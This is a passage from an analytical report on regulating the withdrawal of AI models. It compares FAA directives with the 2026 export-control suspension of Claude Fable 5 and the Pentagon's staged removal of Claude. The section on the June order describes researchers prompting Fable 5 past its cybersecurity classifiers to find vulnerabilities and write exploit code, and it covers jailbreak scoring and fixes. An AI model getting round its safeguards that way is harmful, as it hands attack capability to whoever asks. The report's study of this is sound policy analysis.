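Some of the 7,000 products will be parts of other products, so the shutdown can stop those too. Suppose 100 of them are services such as document readers, and each has 50 business customers that build it into their own software. If half of those customers have no other supplier, another 2,500 products that never used the halted model directly will stop.

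In practice, many products would keep running with some features missing or with a weaker model, and a few large customers might need as much capacity as thousands of small ones. If capacity ran short, providers might serve the large customers first, much as repair shops favor the most profitable jobs. Spare capacity can also be hard to use. Fox warns that the stored aircraft are "not a ready reserve," and that licenses or restricted technical information sometimes prevent airlines from using existing repair capacity. Contracts or privacy rules might likewise prevent an AI company from using a suitable model.

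### Two outages at GitHub Copilot

Public records of outages can help a regulator replace the invented numbers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers models from several developers, including Anthropic's Fable 5. On July 29, 2026, a problem at an outside provider made some Fable 5 requests fail for about two hours, while the other models kept working. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that the failure rate peaked at 21% for Fable 5 but averaged 0.006% across all Copilot requests.

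A longer outage had occurred two weeks earlier, on July 16. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that it lasted four and a half hours, with an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of almost 31%. Users could avoid the errors by selecting another model or Auto, which lets Copilot choose the model. GitHub's first public notice came about three and a half hours after the outage began, so many users presumably had to find these workarounds themselves.

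The 0.006% mostly reflects how few requests were exposed, so it doesn't prove that fallbacks work. If an average of 1% of Fable 5's requests failed over those two hours, and no other model had unusual failures, then Fable 5 was handling only 0.6% of Copilot's requests. If the average was 10%, its share was only 0.06%. A product that sent every request to Fable 5 would have had all of them exposed to the failures.

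Copilot is also an easy case because programmers can check its work and try another model in seconds, while a hospital can't let its staff pick a new model for calculating doses. The outages were short and partial, so other providers needed little spare capacity to absorb the users who switched. These outages are good evidence that a product with several models can keep working after losing one for an afternoon. A complete withdrawal lasting weeks would be much harder to handle, and some businesses reported losses when Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026.

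### When many products share one model

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many organizations rely on the same algorithm. These organizations can all fail together, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing fails. In their mathematical model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgment. The algorithm is the better choice for either firm alone, but if both use it, they can make worse hires overall because they repeat the same mistakes.

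This could explain why companies choose the same model even if all of them would be safer with more variety. Each company benefits from using the best model, and switching to a worse one would do little to reduce the risk of a simultaneous failure, which they all share.

Having several developers doesn't guarantee variety either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

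Some fallbacks therefore won't count in the estimate. If the regulator halts a model because of a fault, it should test the likely replacements for the same fault before assuming that products can move to them. In the example above, if half of the 4,000 places at other providers were on models with the same fault, only 2,000 would count.

A halt can also leave the market more concentrated. Suppose four models each serve a quarter of all products. If the regulator halts one and all its customers choose the same replacement, the replacement will serve half. A fault in the replacement would then stop twice as many products as before, and those products would have fewer models to switch to.

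### Whether a model can become too costly to halt

Some people will argue that once enough products depend on a model, stopping it would be too disruptive for any regulator to do, and the invented example seems to support this. Suppose the same proportions of makers need one, four and 26 weeks, and the other providers have the same capacity. With 1,000 products, capacity is never a problem, and the average product loses 2.7 weeks of service. With 10,000, the average is 3.2 weeks. With 40,000, it is nearly 17 weeks, because products have to wait up to nine months for a place at another provider.

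But a shortage of substitutes also makes a gradual halt worse. In a gradual halt, the regulator could let each product keep using the model until a replacement was available. With 40,000 products, an immediate halt would mean losing 666,000 product-weeks of service. A gradual one would avoid that loss, but customers would spend the same 666,000 product-weeks using a faulty model. The question for each product is still whether a week without it is worse than a week with the fault, however many other products use the model. It may be worse for an ambulance dispatcher but not for a shopping assistant.

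Scale matters when a product's users rely on one another as backups. A hospital whose scheduling software stops can send some patients elsewhere, but not if the software has stopped at every hospital in the city. However, a widely used model is a more attractive target for attackers, so a fault may do more harm each week the model keeps running. Either effect can be larger, so a regulator would have to estimate both for each fault.

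The Pratt & Whitney case shows that a regulator can act against a part that a large industry depends on. The FAA tightened its requirements while airlines were already short of engines, even though this left hundreds of airplanes idle. But it never had to stop every GTF-powered airplane at once, because it could have the most dangerous disks inspected first and set limits for the others. Most of the fleet kept flying. An AI regulator could sort the products that use a model by risk in this way, but not the copies of the model itself.

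The belief that a model is too disruptive to halt can itself do harm, because a developer that expects regulators to hesitate has less reason to look for faults or help its customers prepare for a shutdown. Pratt & Whitney's $5.4 billion charge gave it a strong incentive to prevent another such failure, but an AI developer whose contracts excluded liability for its customers' losses would have a weaker one.

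A regulator could reduce the disruption from a halt by estimating how many products would stop before anything goes wrong. It might ask the developers of the most widely used models how many customers have a tested fallback, and ask other providers how much traffic they could accept in a day, a week and a month. If the results resembled the case with 40,000 products, it could require the makers of safety-critical products to practice switching regularly, and pay providers to keep some computers in reserve for those products.

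## Switching off a hosted model at once: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer in less than five hours. Companies that had built the models into their products got no advance warning. Fable 5 stayed off for almost 19 days. The order was an export control, but it had nearly the same effect as a component directive that takes a part out of service immediately.

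### From release to order

Anthropic released both models on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work, through the Project Glasswing program. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work.

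Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

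The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw Fable 5.

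The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, because US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export." Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

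Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that the companies that host or resell the models, and their business customers, would have had to enforce the restriction as well as Anthropic.

### How the shutdown reached other products

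Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, for all users in all regions. Other companies announced the change over the following hours. The table gives Eastern times. Most are the times of public notices, so the actual cutoffs may have come earlier or later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a suspension notice |
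| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts a notice for Bedrock |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, a workspace app, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| June 13, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, a web hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

The times of the Anthropic and Amazon notices come from IsDown's copies, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which appear to use universal time. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on June 12 but did not give a time.

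Anthropic's older models stayed available. Copilot users could still choose Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, and Amazon told Bedrock customers they could keep using Opus 4.8 "in full confidence."

Products differed in how they handled work already set up on Fable 5. Notion lets customers build agents that carry out tasks, and it switched the agents that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Netlify's AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to AI models. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests for Fable 5 failed, so customers needed their own fallback. In these notices, neither company explained what happened to half-finished tasks.

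Outage data can also mislead a regulator. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, after about two days, although Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Notion kept its incident open until then. Someone who compared the two records without knowing the history would conclude that Notion had a much longer outage, even though its customers had the better fallback.

### What security firms lost

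The losses that security specialists described were mostly missed chances to find flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defenses. She thinks the suspension shortened the limited time defenders have to prepare before attackers make full use of advanced AI. She also warned that restrictions based on nationality could split security teams, many of which include foreign employees, and push people toward less transparent workarounds.

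Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the suspension weakened defenses because attackers would not respect it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a suit by Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. The company asked the court to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

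On June 14, security leaders sent Lutnick and the national cyber director an open letter asking them to lift the order. They argued that the bypass only let users review code for security flaws, and that other models could do the same. The signers included executives and experts from Google, Adobe and Zoom. The letter had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

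Some security specialists criticized the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, told SC Media that its statements contradicted each other. He also noted that lifting the order would still have left most defenders without Mythos, because Anthropic limited the model to Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down a danger they had previously emphasized.

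None of these people quantified the damage. Their warnings are plausible, since a model that finds more flaws helps whoever uses it first. But to show how much protection they lost, the affected firms would have had to compare the flaws they found with and without the models.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the law requires but not the facts that led him to find it.

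Officials gave more of their reasoning elsewhere. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. That could explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards would not make a less guarded model any more dangerous. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

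The government had good reason to take a bypass seriously. Anthropic itself described safeguards as the difference between the public model and one it had considered too dangerous to release widely. On the first day, officials did not know how much more the technique might bypass. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought Anthropic had invited the order by marketing its product as a weapon.

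Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It wrote that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

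Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the openly available Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore could not have kept that ability from attackers.

These tests cannot rule out that a variation on the technique would have unlocked something worse, but the government has not published evidence that one did. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the findings. On the public evidence, the bypass might have justified a pause of a few days while testers explored its limits, but it only weakly justifies keeping Fable 5 offline until July.

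Accounts also differ on whether the government had cleared the model in advance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, while another source close to the company said only that officials had not objected. Earlier clearance would not have ruled out a later order, just as the FAA can find an approved engine design unsafe.

### What changed before the models returned

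Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks within days, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. Some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first. On June 26, Lutnick allowed access to it for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). This order makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models,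 because a short list of known users is easier to supervise than the public.

On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible. The company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners.

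The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users receive a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which partly confirms Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

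Anthropic also made commitments to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three that Lutnick cited when he lifted the controls: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

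It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the government. A classifier that blocks one technique addresses Amazon's finding but does little about a suspected Chinese user of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If the old safeguards were already that strong, the commitments may have mattered more than the classifier.

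Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on four questions:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. An AI regulator could use such a scale much as the FAA uses hazard ratios, to separate a fault that needs immediate action from one that can wait for a repair. But the regulator would need to set the scores independently, because a developer benefits from low scores for its own faults.

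### Comparison with a component directive

The June 12 letter had the practical effect of a severe component directive but contained little of what a directive gives the people who must comply.

| | Component directive | Letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | Describes the fault and the harm it could cause | Cites a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without the facts behind it |
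| Published text | The FAA publishes it in the Federal Register, sometimes after sending it to owners | Commerce sent it privately, and Bloomberg published it on June 16 |
| Scope | Products identified by model, part or serial number | Two named models, but only when foreign nationals have access |
| Compliance time | A set number of hours, cycles or days, or before further flight | Immediate, and "until further notice" |
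| Prescribed fix | An inspection, repair, replacement or limit on use | None |
| Exceptions | An owner can ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance, meaning another way to correct the condition | Anthropic could apply for a license |

Speed alone does not explain these gaps, because the FAA's emergency directive on CFM56-7B fan blades still specified which engines operators had to inspect, how to inspect them and what to do about a crack.

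Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which the need to keep a security flaw from attackers doesn't explain. Amazon, GitHub and Netlify all referred customers to Anthropic's statement because there was no official text to show them. Companies with only American staff could not read the order to find out whether it applied to them.

The restriction's scope caused the most unnecessary disruption. An airworthiness directive's applicability statement identifies the affected parts, so an owner can check a serial number to see whether the directive applies. Lutnick's letter made the restriction depend on who was using the model. In aviation, this would be like leaving an engine in service but barring foreigners from every airplane that has it, when airlines have no way to check passports. The airlines would have to ground those airplanes for everyone, including Americans.

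A prescribed fix could have allowed a milder order. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Commerce might have required Anthropic to send *all* security-related coding requests there until a new classifier was ready, while most other uses continued. A classifier would still have had to recognize those requests, though, and officials had just seen evidence that someone could get around one. The order would at least have given both sides something definite to test.

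The license procedure gave Anthropic a way to seek an exception, and Lutnick used an exemption to bring Mythos 5 back, but there was no public standard for granting one. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and whether he had tested other models in the same way (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

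The legal basis was also less settled than part 39. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about Fable 5, whose users see its answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that people can train a rival model on enough of those answers. That argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because export rules do not normally treat the possibility of reconstructing a technology as a release of it.

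Some of this criticism applies more to the choice of law than to the people who used it. Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from adversaries, not to repair faulty products, and that purpose doesn't call for a fix or a reasonable deadline for customers. A regulator with powers like the FAA's could have issued an order better suited to the problem the same evening.

### Speed and dependence

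Anthropic took less than five hours to remove a model from its own services and from other companies' products around the world. Even the FAA's emergency fan-blade inspections gave operators weeks. A host could probably cut off an older model just as fast, without first tracing the products that use it. Open-weight models can't be cut off this way because they lack central control.

The suspension is much weaker evidence about what happens to the products, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Forrester judged that most businesses had not yet built it into anything important and that substantial harm to them was unlikely. GitHub had left it off by default for business customers and was still introducing it gradually. Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" refers to how many could use it, not how many relied on it.

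Customers also had an unusually good fallback. Most products that adopted Fable 5 that week had presumably been running on an older model the week before, so their makers knew that the older model worked. There was probably enough computing capacity too, since shutting down Fable 5 freed the computers that had been running it. The suspension therefore did not test what happens when fallbacks and computing capacity are scarce, as in the invented estimate for 10,000 products.

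The same order could have been much more disruptive a year later. By then, businesses might have rewritten their instructions for Fable 5, given it tasks that Opus 4.8 could not do, and stopped testing the older model. Notion's switch to Opus 4.8, also an Anthropic model, would not have helped its customers if the government had barred them from using any of the company's models, as the Pentagon had done for its contractors' military work a few months earlier.

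## Removing an embedded model in stages: the Pentagon's order against Claude

Few businesses had built Fable 5 into important work when the June order took it offline. The Pentagon had a harder job when it decided in February 2026 to remove Claude, because it had used Anthropic's models since 2024 and relied on them to analyze intelligence. Removing them took about seven months.

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off for the Pentagon the way it later switched off Fable 5. The company delivered each model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and could not access, alter or shut it down afterwards, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The military and its suppliers had to remove Claude from their own systems, much as airline mechanics have to remove a faulty engine.

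### From a contract dispute to a removal order

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused on February 26.

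| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| About an hour later | Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and bars military contractors from all business with it |
| March 3 | Hegseth makes the formal determination, which Anthropic receives the next day |
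| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sets a deadline of 180 days for removal |
| March 26 | A federal judge temporarily blocks the two February orders and a designation under one of two laws |
| April 2 | Davies issues a second memo, with a new period of 180 days |

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. It usually applies to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

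The second memo moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained it, found it almost identical to the first, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." She probably rewrote it because of the judge's order a week earlier, which still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers.

### How far the order reached

Hegseth's post barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have prevented a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The post also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, although much of that service reached the military through contractors who were no longer supposed to deal with Anthropic.

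The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on all business, but it never withdrew the ban. By then law firms had advised defense contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of its business customers had asked about the consequences.

Davies's March memo was narrower. CBS News reported that it gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts. It also covered all systems and networks inside the Pentagon, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. MeriTalk describes the restriction that has survived in court as a ban on contractors using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, so a contractor can still use Claude for its other customers.

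Contractors still had trouble working out what they had to remove. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude's help. For example, an engineer might have used Claude to write part of a program and then stopped using it. If the danger is that Anthropic might alter a future model, the finished program is harmless. But if Claude wrote code with a hidden flaw, removing Claude would leave the flaw in the program. An order against a model should therefore specify whether it covers what the model has already produced.

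Even with clear rules, a contractor may not know what its suppliers use. In a Reuters story carried by CGTN (2026), the government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

### Whether removal finished on time

The Pentagon started slowly. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

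On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The original six months and the first 180-day deadline had already passed. The figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% could have been a few minor programs or the ones hardest to replace.

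*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. According to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), several sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude at the start of that month, including for operations against Iran. If those sources are right, the Pentagon also missed its extended deadline of September 29 by a few days.

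Some of this late use may have been authorized. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the March memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical work with no viable alternative. A unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. No exemption seems to have become public, so it is unclear whether the last users had permission.

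Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on February 27, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An agency that offers Claude mainly as a separate chat tool can remove it by closing accounts. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, but on March 2 it was telling staff to find out what depended on it. The judge blocked the president's order less than four weeks later, so these agencies' experience shows little about how they would manage without Claude for long.

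### Why a simple swap took months

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the data analysis company that hosted Claude on secure military networks: "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Claude also had a fairly limited role there, mostly summarizing information, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The delays came from the work before and after the swap.

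First, a replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months." Anthropic had received clearance to support top secret projects after an 18-month review. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the February orders, but more than three months later the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements.

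Approving a company doesn't establish that its model can do the job, so the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before anyone can use it in operations, even when it replaces an earlier Claude. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. A different company's model needs the same testing, and a good score on one task is little evidence of how well a model will do on another. For example, a model that summarizes long reports well may still overlook a vehicle in a satellite image.

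Even if technicians can install the new model in minutes, they still have to check each prompt and tool built around the old one separately. In a hypothetical case, an analyst has spent months refining instructions that make Claude list every uncertain detail at the end of a summary. The new model might put those details in the middle or leave them out, and a program that reads only the end of each summary would miss them, possibly without showing an error message.

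Users also have to unlearn habits, because people who work with a model for months learn which of its answers to double-check. Kahn expects that some will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, and that they may trust the new model too much at first. People with the most customized workflows have the most to relearn. Her warning remains a prediction because the Pentagon has not published error rates from before and after the change.

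### Maven and Lockheed Martin

The best-known system that used Claude was Maven, Palantir's software for analyzing military intelligence. According to 吳, Claude helped sort large amounts of satellite and drone imagery and identify potential targets. A former defense official told the BBC that removing such deeply integrated tools would be painful.

Michael gave a much more positive account in September. He told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago," and that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had a strong interest in presenting the change as a success, and he gave no test results. Still, Maven plausibly moved before many smaller systems, because one company maintains it and can make the same change for all its users.

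Michael admitted a mistake unrelated to Anthropic's contract terms. He said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now wants several models.

Lockheed Martin, the weapons and aircraft manufacturer, said it did not depend on any single model vendor, which would put it in a better position. Fortune (2026) reported that the designation could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. A company with several suppliers already has contracts and staff experience with other models, but it may not have a tested fallback for every product, and a program may still work properly only with Claude.

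Other contractors had a harder time. The trade associations reported terminated contracts and disrupted work, and said that some members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. The associations supported Anthropic's case and had reason to stress the harm, but products designed around a single model would probably need re-engineering.

### Two laws and two rulings

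Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. It won the first case and lost the second.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under section 3252 of title 10. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that it was aimed at hidden attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that

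- the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment;
- Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted;
- nothing in the Pentagon's records showed that it had considered milder measures, as the law requires.

Her ruling also covered the president's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier under ordinary purchasing rules.

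The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identifies the provision as section 4713 of title 41. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend this designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one.

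Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law more broadly than Lin had read section 3252. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and he held that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

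Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" refers to deceptive acts, not to restrictions that a contractor states openly, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage." She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision.

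Neither ruling identified a defect in Claude. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates.

The closest thing to a malfunction in Lin's account happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The problem was a bad setup for one customer, which would not justify an order against every product that used the model.

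The Pentagon's case is useful evidence about how to remove a model. It offers almost no evidence of how dangerous a model must be before a regulator halts it, because the case was about whether a buyer could trust a supplier that would not accept its terms.

### Designing an order for an embedded model

The Pentagon said the matter was too urgent to hear from Anthropic before acting, yet it kept using Claude for another seven months. Lin saw no emergency, while the appeals court accepted the need for speed. Both the urgency and the delay would make more sense if the order had distinguished the installed model from future versions. An installed copy of Claude does not change, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new one. If future versions are the danger, an authority can ban them immediately and give users time to replace the copy they have.

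Katsas objected that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." That is a good reason not to keep an old model for years, but a weak reason not to keep it for the few months needed to replace it. Banning new versions would not be enough, however, if the installed copy were faulty.

A regulator could also set several deadlines instead of one. Operators might have three weeks to list every use of the model, two months to submit a replacement for approval, and two more months to compare both models on the same tasks before removing the old one. The right periods would depend on the fault and the product. Missed early deadlines would show which operators were in trouble while there was still time to help them. Each operator should report how many uses it has left and what they are, so that "90%" has a definite meaning.

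The authority would be responsible for some of the delay. If only approved models may run on a network, operators can't switch to a new one until the authority approves it. Reviewers should start evaluating likely replacements while officials are still drafting the order, or better, approve a second model before anyone needs it.

The order should also keep the old supplier available to help. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move to another company's model, but Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could have made that harder. A developer facing lawsuits over a dangerous fault might be less willing to help, so a regulator may need the power to require technical support until every operator has switched.

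The Pentagon had an advantage over an ordinary regulator because it was removing the model largely from its own systems. It knew the consequences of a delay and could change the deadline with a memo. A regulator that ordered hospitals to remove a model would have to learn from them which uses could not safely end by the deadline.

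## Granting exceptions and lifting the order

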